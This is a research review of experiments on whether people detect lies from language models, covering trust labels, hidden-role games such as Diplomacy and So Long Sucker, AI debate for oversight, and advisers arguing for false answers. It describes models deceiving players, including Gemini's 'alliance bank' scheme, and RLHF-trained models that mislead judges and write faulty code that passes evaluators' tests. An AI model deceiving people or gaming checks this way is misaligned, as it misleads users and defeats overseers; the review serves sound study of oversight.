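A guessing game played without communication provides evidence that some people expect goodwill from language models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a "beauty contest" in April 2024. Each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, with ties splitting the prize. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If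 the others have worked that out too, the best guess is about 22, and further rounds of this reasoning lead toward zero. Zero is the only number everyone can pick without anyone gaining by switching, although real players usually choose numbers well above it.

The students played this game against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic.

| | Against students | Against chatbots |
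|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29 | 23 |
| Players who chose zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the players to explain their choices against the chatbots. Of the 11 who chose zero, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everybody would choose zero and share the prize. This surprised the researchers, because the prize is £3 however many people split it, so players gain nothing by cooperating.

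Both expectations were wrong. When Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the game to the models, early versions of ChatGPT (3.5) and Claude (2), both chose 50. A player who misjudged the models and chose zero still won, because the average of 0, 50 and 50 is 33.3, and two-thirds of that is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50.

The finding about cooperation comes from only four people, and the wider difference is less certain than the averages suggest. Every student played against humans first, so some of the drop may come from what they learned while playing. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions before playing this one against humans. In those sessions alone, the gap between the averages was about 4 points instead of 6, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The share choosing zero still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%.

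People can expect a model to cooperate without expecting it to be honest, and this game gave the models no chance to lie. But a player who thinks an opponent wants to share the prize has little reason to watch for a bluff. Testing whether such players believe more of what a model tells them would require a version of the game with messages.

### Whether machines are accurate

Most research on trust in machines measures something closer to the belief that computers get things right. A later paper, also called *Machine heuristic* (2024), developed a seven-item scale of how strongly people hold the heuristic and identified six groups of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Honesty is not among them. The closest is "fair", but a machine could treat everyone alike and still mislead them.

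People also differ in whether the heuristic makes them trust or distrust machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a paper about software that decides which online posts to remove, distinguishes a positive version of the heuristic from a negative one. Some users think machines are more accurate and precise than people, while others think machines can't make subtle judgments. The same person could consistently believe both, trusting a chatbot about the boiling point of ethanol and distrusting it about whether a joke is offensive.

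In Zhan and colleagues' interviews, a civil servant thought that people without technical knowledge would reason that "the computer must know". A solicitor admitted that he would take an answer on an unfamiliar subject as the truth, although he was the only interviewee who said he checked nearly every answer. The survey respondents already believed that ChatGPT had given them deceptive answers. Of these respondents, 9% always checked what it told them and 44% did so occasionally.

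The behavioural scientist Chiara Longoni has found that people doubt the truth of news written by AI, according to Boston University's *Can We Trust ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence to Do Humans’ Work?* So people may be more willing to trust a machine than a person with their card number, but less willing to trust its reporting. Neither result shows how they would treat a chatbot that makes claims about its own products, where accuracy and motive both matter.

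### When readers know who wrote a text

Experiments in which some readers are told who wrote a text come closer to testing whether people expect machines to tell the truth. In the summer of 2023, Buchanan and Hickman (2023), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, asked people to judge the accuracy of statements written by humans and ChatGPT. Readers could trust a statement, pay to have it fact-checked, or decline to trust it. The researchers planned to tell 150 participants that the author was an AI, 150 that it was a human, and another 150 nothing about the author.

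Readers who knew nothing about the author tended to trust statements more when they believed a human had written them. This may reflect distrust of machines, but the researchers didn't control who these readers thought the author was, so some readers may have doubted a paragraph first and then concluded that ChatGPT wrote it.

*Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024) reports that the preference for humans disappeared among readers who were told whether a human or a machine wrote the text. These readers were equally uncertain about human and machine text, and they bought more fact-checks than readers who saw no label. They were also less confident in their ability to judge whether the paragraph was accurate. Buchanan (2023), in *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN*, attributes the extra fact-checking to this loss of confidence and says it didn't depend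 on whether people trusted humans more than AI.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the claim that people believe machines because they are machines. It suggests that a label works mainly by making readers consider whether the text is accurate. In the terms of truth-default theory, "a human wrote this" can be as much of a trigger as "ChatGPT wrote this", because either one makes the reader think about where the text came from. The effect may have been strongest in 2023, when such labels were new, and it could fade as they become common.

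The AI and human labels were always accurate, so differences between ChatGPT's writing and people's writing could have hidden a difference in trust. Comparing labelled and unlabelled versions of the same text avoids this problem. A better test of trust in machines would put both labels on the same paragraph, which requires misleading some readers.

Buchanan and Hickman also studied mistakes, such as invented citations. Their main measure was which of the three options a reader chose. Someone who pays for a fact-check because chatbots make things up may not have considered that a chatbot might be lying.

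### What trust does to accuracy

If some people trust machines more than they trust each other, they would miss more machine lies, but they would not necessarily be worse at telling machine lies from truths.

The neutral judge in the table below matches Bond and DePaulo's averages for human lies. The other two have the same skill, but the trusting judge needs 0.3 standard deviations more evidence than the neutral judge before calling a statement a lie, and the wary judge needs 0.3 less.

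| | Wary | Neutral | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 59% | 48% | 36% |
| Truths called truths | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Accuracy when half are lies | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy when one in ten is a lie | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| d-prime | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A person with the same d-prime for human and machine lies, but who was neutral towards people and trusting towards machines, would catch 48 of every 100 human lies and only 36 of every 100 machine lies. The person would also make fewer false accusations against the machine. An experimenter who counted only the lies caught would wrongly conclude that machine lies are harder to detect.

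People may catch fewer machine lies because they don't expect machines to lie. This would be a truth bias, and it wouldn't show that lies are harder to detect in fluent text, which is a claim about sensitivity. The evidence so far doesn't establish whether people are biased toward or against believing machines, since they seem more trusting of a machine that books flights and less trusting of one that writes news.

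#### When people can check

Trust and skill are separate only when the judge has nothing but the message to go on. If the judge can look things up, expectations affect how much the judge knows. If the neutral judge checks one statement in five at random and the checks are always right, the judge catches 58% of the lies and disbelieves 31% of the truths, and d-prime rises from 0.23 to about 0.70.

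A person who believes that computers are accurate won't check a machine's claims, so the belief would lower sensitivity as well as raise truth bias. Believing that a machine can't lie would do less damage if the person still expects mistakes. Buchanan and Hickman's labels didn't make readers favour one author over the other, but they could still be useful, because a label that prompts people to pay for a fact-check gets them information that the text doesn't contain.

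### Whether expectations have changed

Public reports of models that deceive to reach a goal might have made people warier, but no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether they have. Some papers published in 2025 used older data. Zhan and colleagues published in October 2025 but held their interviews in January and February 2024, and Barak and Costa-Gomes published in May 2025 but collected their data in April 2024. Kneer's participants responded before ChatGPT existed. Buchanan expected her paper with Hickman to reflect conditions in 2023 and wondered how the same experiment would turn out in 2033.

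The people in these studies had mostly heard about chatbots that make mistakes. If they heard about a model that lied to get its way, they might start to suspect that a false answer can serve a purpose. A survey that asked only whether people trust AI would not detect this change, because people can distrust a chatbot just because they expect it to make mistakes. The survey would need separate questions about whether an AI can lie, whether it would have a reason to, and how often it gets facts wrong.

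No one appears to have studied AI labels, people's beliefs about machines and their success at detecting lies in the same experiment. Such an experiment could show readers true statements and verified lies from one agent, randomly labelling each as coming from a person or a machine. It would ask readers about the three beliefs beforehand, preferably by some days so that the questions didn't make them suspicious. Only half of the readers would be allowed to look up answers.

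An effect on trust would take relatively few judgments to detect. To detect a drop in lie accuracy from 48% to 36% with the usual 80% power, an experiment would need about 280 judgments of lies under each label. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in d-prime would take about 1,250 judgments of lies and as many of truths under each label, and more if each reader judged several statements. An experiment of a few hundred people judging one statement each, which is the scale of most of the studies here, could show that people trust machines more or less than humans, but it would provide very little evidence on whether they are worse at telling machines' lies from truths.

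## What games of hidden roles show

Researchers who study lies told by language models have several reasons to use games such as Mafia, where players try to find a secret gang among them. The researchers assign the roles, so they know who has a motive to mislead. Lying helps a gang member win, so a model may lie without an explicit order, although critics dispute whether the role itself amounts to one. The other players want to find the liar from the start, unlike most people who use a chatbot.

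In Avalon, players secretly belong to a Good or an Evil team. Each round they vote on who will go on a quest, and those chosen then vote in secret on whether it succeeds. A single vote against makes it fail. Good wins after three successes and Evil after three failures. Diplomacy has no secret teams. Its seven players command European powers just before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves, so any player can promise support and attack instead.

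In Avalon, as in Werewolf, a player's role doesn't show whether a given sentence is false. Players can also find a liar without using anything the liar says. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, give an example with five players, two of them Evil. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so Eve is Good.

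### People who beat the models

Two results from 2026 seem to show people detecting lies told by language models. In *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, people played Avalon under three randomly assigned conditions that differed in how many of the Evil players were language models. Evil teams that included a model did far worse than all-human teams, and the team that paired a model with a person did especially badly.

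Lie detection alone does not easily explain the mixed team's poor results. If people were catching the models' lies, an all-model team should have done worst. Poor coordination fits better, because a human may not be able to guess what a model partner will do, and one clumsy vote can expose them both.

The other result comes from So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Nobody can win it without betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* is the developer's own report on an online version in which one person faced three models. Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, members of the public finished 605 games and won 535 of them, or 88.4%. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games on average. The developer counts the 605 games as 605 people, although some may have played more than once.

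Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest games against other models but only 3.7% of its games against people. The developer says people won mainly because the models attacked each other, not because people were better at detecting deception. When a model captured a pile of chips, it targeted another model 86% of the time, whereas a random choice among its three opponents would have hit a model 67% of the time. The person was the first player out in only 3.5% of games. The developer also concludes that AI deception works on AIs and not yet on humans, but these figures suggest that infighting explains the results instead.

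People also had little chance to see through Gemini's best trick. In games among models, it offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them and then declared the bank closed. The phrase "alliance bank" came up only seven times in about 600 games against people. The developer says Gemini "never technically lied" with this scheme, but in one of the quoted messages Gemini promises to return the chips once the board is clean. If Gemini already planned to keep them, it lied about its intention.

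The report also suggests that people tended to target models that drew attention to themselves. They aimed 51% of their captures at Kimi K2 and 4% at Qwen3, which won more often than the other models. These shares roughly match how often people met each model, since Kimi K2 held 55% of the machine seats and Qwen3 about 6% in the 566 games whose line-ups the report lists. The figures therefore provide little evidence that people were judging the models' honesty.

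### Why a win is not a detection

A program's wins and losses don't necessarily show whether it fooled anyone. Meta's Cicero, which combines a language model with a planner that chooses its moves, is an expert Diplomacy player. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, with a margin of error that includes zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero wins through tactics, so its victories over people don't show that they believed it.

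The make-up of the group can also matter more than the talk. In the 1,100 games of Among Us that Milkowski and Weninger had agents play, each additional impostor sharply reduced the crew's chance of winning. The amount of talk and the type of deception the impostors used made almost no difference.

Votes come closer to a judgment of honesty, but players also vote for other reasons. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put one agent into each of 21 online games of Mafia with 64 people in total, who knew that one player was an AI but not which. The agent, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, won about as often as the human players, both as a gang member and as a bystander. The player who had talked most was far more likely than others to be voted out. Players may therefore have voted out some gang members for talking a lot, without disbelieving anything they said.

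After each game, 59.6% of the people correctly named the AI, compared with the roughly 15% expected if they had guessed among about seven other players. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the agent blended in. The AI's messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people, which may have helped players identify it. The result measures how well people recognized the AI, not how well they detected its lies.

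The game recorded every vote, so someone could compare how often bystanders voted against gang members played by the agent and by humans. But there would be little data to compare, because if the roles were assigned at random, the agent was in the gang in only five or six of the 21 games.

### Verdicts on single messages in Diplomacy

Researchers have used Diplomacy to get judgments of individual messages. Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected twelve games between people in which senders marked whether each of their messages was a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues adopted the method for 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Senders marked each message as true, a lie or neutral, and receivers marked whether they thought it was a lie. The 69 human players were recruited from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 a game, and knew beforehand that they would face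 a machine.

| Messages that people received | From people | From Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,276 | 6,960 |
| Receiver thought it was a lie | 162 (7.1%) | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Sender marked it as a lie | 45 (2.0%) | no label |
| Program found a broken commitment | 35 (1.5%) | 53 (0.8%) |

Of the 45 lies that people told each other, the receivers caught five. That is a lie accuracy of 11%. They also suspected 157 of the other 2,231 messages, or 7%, which gives

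d-prime = z(0.11) − z(0.07) ≈ −1.22 − (−1.47) = 0.25

This is almost exactly Bond and DePaulo's average for strangers in a laboratory, but the match is partly luck. With only 45 lies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.75. Still, the result gives no sign that keen players with a stake in the outcome are much better at detecting lies than anyone else.

The players' overall accuracy was 91%, but they would have scored 98% by believing everything. Only 3% of their accusations were correct. Lies are rare even in a game famous for betrayal, and lies about moves are rarer still. Deceptive moves make up fewer than 1.7% of all messages in *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which reuses the twelve games between people.

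#### Were people right to suspect Cicero?

People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as they suspected each other's. Nobody labelled Cicero's messages as true or false, so the accuracy of these suspicions can't be calculated. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead used a program that compares what a player promised with the move that followed. By that measure, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other.

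Only 51% of the broken commitments the program flags are real, and it finds 71% of the real ones. It also misses false assurances about an alliance or a third player. But it flagged 53 of Cicero's messages, while people suspected 1,005, so most of the suspicions were probably unfounded unless Cicero often misled people in ways the program cannot detect.

One explanation is that people are warier of a machine when they know lying is part of the game. By the end of a game, players were fairly good at recognising Cicero (an F-score of 0.81, where 1 means no missed machines and no false alarms). They also lied to Cicero more than to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller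 relative gap that still suggests people treated Cicero differently.

Wariness of machines is one possible explanation, but Cicero also won 20 of the 24 games, and people may distrust whoever is beating them. Its messages were also businesslike and did little to build alliances. People changed their planned move to follow its suggestions 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. They may not have trusted Cicero, or its suggestions may not have suited them.

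If wariness is the cause, it counts against the idea that people presume machines are honest, at least when they know in advance that everyone has a reason to lie. It would also change only their bias, not their ability to tell lies from truth.

### A language model in the judge's seat

Kao and colleagues had the opposite impression, that machine liars are harder to catch than human ones, but their detector was a language model, GPT-4-turbo. It beat random guessing at naming at least one gang member by 14.5 points in Mafia games played by GPT-4o and by 18.3 points in games played by people, a gap of under four points.

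Kao and colleagues say the result is consistent no matter how many days of play the detector read, but their figures show a reversal. After one day, the detector succeeded on 31% of the machine games, which is below chance, and on 46% of the human ones. After four days, it succeeded on 78% of the machine games and 62.5% of the human ones. Only nine machine games and eight human games lasted that long, so the reversal may be noise. Much of the overall gap may be noise too.

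They also counted everything a gang member said as a lie. The detector's explanations cite voting patterns and who died in the night, as well as what players said. In one game, the detector accused a bystander, Elliot, partly because he had attacked and voted against River, who was in the gang. Most human players would count that in Elliot's favour.

Even a better-designed detector probably couldn't take a person's place without a check against real people. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models leaned towards "true" when asked simply whether a text was deceptive. Asking them to reason step by step pushed the smaller models towards "deceptive", while larger ones kept their truth bias. A verdict that shifts with the wording of a prompt can't show how trusting people are. Kao and colleagues avoided this problem by making the detector name exactly two players, but that doesn't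 make it read a game as a person would.

Giving a model a persona doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* describes research in which models took the role of an FBI agent or an undergraduate when judging, and the persona made no meaningful difference to their accuracy or bias. A detector also reads a finished transcript, so it can't question a suspect and nobody accuses it.

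In So Long Sucker, Gemini's games against other models suggested that it would win most of its long games against people, but it won only about one in 27. Although winning is an imperfect measure of how well people detect lies, the result shows that games against models can be a poor guide to games against people.

### Misleading people without false statements

Milkowski and Weninger's agents deceived mostly by equivocating. The paper's example is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% of their deceptive remarks were false statements, and another 0.7% left out something important, such as a killing nearby.

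If a remark like the one about Storage is true, it is not a lie under the definition most researchers use. An experiment that counts only false statements as lies would therefore miss all but about one in 45 of these deceptive remarks, and it would score people wrongly on the rest. It would mark a listener who trusted the remark about Storage as correct, even though the remark had misled them, and would count a listener's doubt about it as a false accusation.

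Counting only false statements as lies can greatly reduce a judge's measured skill. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 misleading remarks, of which 22 are false, and 1,000 honest ones. The judge suspects 60% of the misleading remarks, whether or not they are false, and 20% of the honest ones, for a d-prime of about 1.1. If the experimenter counts only the 22 false remarks as lies, the other 978 are counted as truths. The judge then appears to suspect 40% of truths, and d-prime falls to about 0.5, although the judge's responses are the same.

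Counting every vague remark as a lie would be no better, because the innocent crew were vague too. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking listeners what they now believe, for instance whether Red was in the room where the body lay, and comparing their answers with the game's log. This method would also suit human deceivers, since Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top Diplomacy players deliberately mislead their opponents without ever saying anything untrue.

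The proportions may be very different for other agents, because Milkowski and Weninger tested only one small model. In games of So Long Sucker among models, the developer found 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted what it told the others. In one, which is much closer to an ordinary lie, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow and then told Yellow that they could win together.

### What a game has to record

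To measure how well people detect lies, a game must record both the listener's verdict and the truth about what was judged. In RogueAI, visitors gave a verdict on a player by choosing between two agents. Avalon produces a similar verdict in every round, and Rahimirad and colleagues scored each vote on a proposed party, by people as well as machines, as a prediction of whether the party contained an Evil player. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026), which studies Secret Hitler, likewise scores how well players identify roles separately from other aspects of play.

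Rahimirad and colleagues used these scores to study an agent that tries to detect liars. It played only on the Good side, so its 67% win rate against novices doesn't measure whether people notice a machine's lies. The same scoring would work with a model on the Evil side. But players vote on a party based on failed quests as well as talk, so researchers would need to compare the votes with what a player could have worked out from the events alone, as in the case of Eve.

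Verdicts on messages are better for studying lies, but the label for each message must be set before the outcome, since a broken promise may have been sincere. Wongkamjan and colleagues had much of the data needed to check whether promises were sincere. They logged the planned moves from which Cicero writes its messages, and people entered their own planned moves before each round of negotiation. The researchers used these plans to measure persuasion, but comparing a promise with the plan behind it could also show whether the two conflicted.

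The listener should also give the verdict when the message arrives, before later events reveal the truth, and should say whether the sender seems to be a machine. Because asking for verdicts makes people suspicious, researchers could ask only half of the players and compare how the two groups act on the same kinds of lies.

When lies are rare, measuring how well people detect them takes many games. People told each other 45 lies in 24 games of Diplomacy. At that rate, collecting the 1,250 judgments of lies needed to detect a difference of 0.2 in d-prime would take about 670 games, each lasting three hours. Games with secret teams should produce lies faster, since some players have to hide which team they are on from the first round.

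## Whether people catch an assistant that argues for a false answer

Diplomacy players expect some of the messages they receive to be lies, but people who ask an assistant a factual question mainly want the answer and may not be thinking about the assistant's honesty. Several experiments recreate this situation by having a model argue for a false answer and recording the person's final answer. They also vary the information available to the person, such as passages from a source, the results of earlier advice or the arguments of a second adviser who disagrees.

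### One adviser who is wrong half the time

In the simplest design, called consultancy, an adviser receives one of two possible answers to a question and argues for it, whether or not it is right. The judge doesn't know which answer is right, but can question the adviser before choosing. The adviser's answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Only the adviser could read the story, but the adviser could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew. The adviser was a person, usually a university debater, in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

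Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. To make the model more persuasive, they had it draft each argument 16 times, and a program picked the draft that seemed most likely to convince a judge. Their 21 human judges made 953 decisions. Both teams also ran a debate version, in which two advisers who had read the story argued for opposite answers.

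| Judges' accuracy | One adviser | Two advisers debating |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

All of these figures are far above the 54% accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found for detecting human lies. The judges had verified quotations to work with, and Levine's research shows that people detect lies much better when they know something about the situation. In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers, with no adviser, scored 60%.

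The overall figures hide a difference between honest and dishonest advisers. Michael and colleagues found that judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human adviser argued for it. When GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer, judges rejected it 87% of the time, but they accepted only 74% of the right answers it argued for. If rejecting an answer counts as an accusation, then

d-prime = z(0.87) − z(0.26) ≈ 1.13 − (−0.64) = 1.77

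That is about seven times Bond and DePaulo's average for human lies, but it is based on only 76 sessions and an adviser that lied badly. Michael and colleagues think clumsy lies made the deception easy to spot, while an honest adviser that never slipped up still left judges in doubt. They also suspect that GPT-4's training in honesty made it bad at arguing for wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every mistake the judges made. In 74% of the mistakes involving a single adviser, the judge had failed to get a key passage from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge had agreed with the adviser despite having no plausible evidence. Asking questions didn't solve the problem. A dishonest adviser won't quote a passage that contradicts its answer, and an honest one can't if the story has none, so the judge sees no such passage either way.

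### A second adviser who disagrees

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to find the missing passage. Debate raised accuracy by ten points in two of the three comparisons in the table. It made no difference with GPT-4, which rarely rebutted its opponent well and kept repeating itself. About a third of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted.

Debate also helped more than a single adviser on a subject where people already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after they heard from AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after people consulted a single adviser. Among people with mainstream beliefs, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Listening to one adviser can make people who already know something less accurate,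 whereas the readers of the science-fiction questions had little accuracy to lose because they started out knowing almost nothing.

Debate may also depend on quotations that the advisers can't fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an adviser could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right. When language models were the judges, accuracy fell if the advisers could argue but not quote, and was highest when the judge saw only quotations. The researchers didn't run this comparison with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

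### Short of time, with an adviser trained to win approval

The judges in these experiments couldn't read the source. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave judges the source but little time to use it. They compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They didn't tell the models to argue for anything false.

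In the first task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the second, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The reading task used two versions of the training. One rewarded the model for answers that a simulated judge of such questions would accept, and the other rewarded it for answers that chatbot users in general would prefer.

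| Share of verdicts that were wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, simulated judge | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. On the reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the model was trained with the simulated judge, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general preferences. In programming, the share rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues report that the trained reading model picked out favourable evidence or made it up, and gave consistent arguments with subtle logical flaws.

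The programming result suggests that outside checks catch less when the assistant has been trained to pass similar checks. The students could test each program and did better than the readers, both before and after the model's training. But in a pilot they had written only two or three simple tests per program, and the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' tests.

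It is harder to say how much a longer time limit would have helped, because Wen and colleagues didn't run a version without a limit. Readers with unlimited time answer 89% of the hard questions in this collection correctly, but they work from the text alone, with no adviser steering them. People also may not use all the time they have. In the first of a later set of experiments on advice, students could talk to a model for up to five minutes about each question but stopped after 1.2 minutes on average.

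### Learning that the adviser was wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps giving them false answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students got about half right, as they would by guessing. Each person then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it was a language model or that someone had told it what to argue.

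The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to say false things. Its record on the first four questions was all correct, half correct or all wrong. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer. In some versions, participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

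| Share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure and right, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: sure, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |

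The first two experiments used a question the participant was unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance. The third used the question the participant had got right with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a false one. It also assigned people to feedback at random, which makes the comparison more reliable than the one between the first two experiments.

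Without feedback, four false answers in a row did not reduce people's trust. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people became warier, but 61% of those who were unsure still followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. The same group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

In the third experiment, feedback raised the share of people who kept their correct answer from 52% to 79% when the adviser had always been wrong, but lowered it from 62% to 33% when the adviser had always been right. Each group had only about 50 people, but the pattern makes sense because feedback on an honest record gives people good reason to believe the next answer. An agent that lies only when it has something to gain would build up this kind of record.

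People who got no feedback rejected many false answers but trusted the adviser just as much on the next question. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

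#### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants given the same instructions. On the first question, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. A good track record made GPT-5 more persuasive but had almost no effect on how persuasive human advisers were.

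Afterwards, 94% of the participants who had talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. They had believed it anyway, whereas the Diplomacy players suspected a machine's messages twice as often as a person's. This may be because the Diplomacy players knew they were facing an opponent, while these participants thought they were getting advice. These participants also had no money at stake, so they had less reason to be careful.

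### Whether false claims persuade less than true ones

If lies were harder to defend than truths, people could do reasonably well without feedback or outside sources. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't have affected the result. People switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% of the time when it was false. If half the answers had been true, people would have ended up right about 55% of the time. The d-prime is 0.32. Both figures are close to those for people judging strangers' lies.

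The advantage for true claims grew with people's confidence in their own answer, from about one point for those who were 50% sure to about 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Most of the difference came from people who were right to begin with, because the surer they were, the harder they were to talk out of their answer. Prior knowledge therefore helps, but confidence is a poor guide to who has it, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

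People in the third experiment who saw only a line stating the supposed correct answer, with no reasons, also accepted false answers at least as readily as true ones in the earlier rounds without feedback. Only 17% switched their final answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. Arguments made the adviser much more persuasive, but they also gave people something to find fault with.

Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a wider gap than GPT-5's 78% and 63%. This seems to support the view that fluent machine text hides falsehoods, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Human advisers also wrote messages about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they often knew little about the subject. Even when arguing for a true answer, 35% of them made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.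 Readers may have been reacting more to ignorance than to dishonesty.

### Explanations and warnings

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, had 1,192 participants judge news headlines that an AI system had labelled true or false, which produced 23,840 observations. A wrong label shifted people's beliefs further when the system added a deceptive explanation, and these explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Being reflective by temperament did not reliably protect people. They were better at seeing through logically invalid explanations, in which the reasons had no bearing on whether the headline was true. People can notice that kind of flaw without knowing the facts, but when false reasons would settle the matter if they were true, the argument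 itself has no flaw to notice.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether a warning helps. They asked ChatGPT general-knowledge questions, checked that its answers were right, and then had it rewrite each answer with slight or heavy fabrications. The researchers call these hallucinations, but they are instructed lies under the working definition because ChatGPT had already given the right answer. When the question was what colour the sun looks from space, the genuine answer was white, the slightly fabricated one was pale violet, and the heavily fabricated one was neon green, a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

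Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a note with every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's, that the answer might contain inaccurate information.

| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slight fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Heavy fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people doubt the fabrications a little more without making them doubt the genuine answers. That counts against the prediction that general warnings increase correct and false accusations alike. Many people know something about the questions used, and a warning may prompt them to use that knowledge. Even with the warning, the average rating for slight fabrications was still above the midpoint of the scale.

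The ratings don't show whether people recognized the fabrications by their content or their tone. The heavy fabrications were further from the truth, but they were also written like conspiracy theories, and even the slight example began with "Surprisingly". Someone who knew nothing about the sun might have rated all three answers in the right order by tone alone.

### How much attention to style could add

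None of these experiments told people to watch how the adviser wrote, so they can only suggest how attention to style compares with other kinds of help. Michael and colleagues examined the mistakes judges made with a single adviser. Judges had been swayed by rhetoric in 8% of these mistakes and had relied on superficial behaviour in 8%. In 52%, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser, and closer attention to the adviser's style would not have supplied it.

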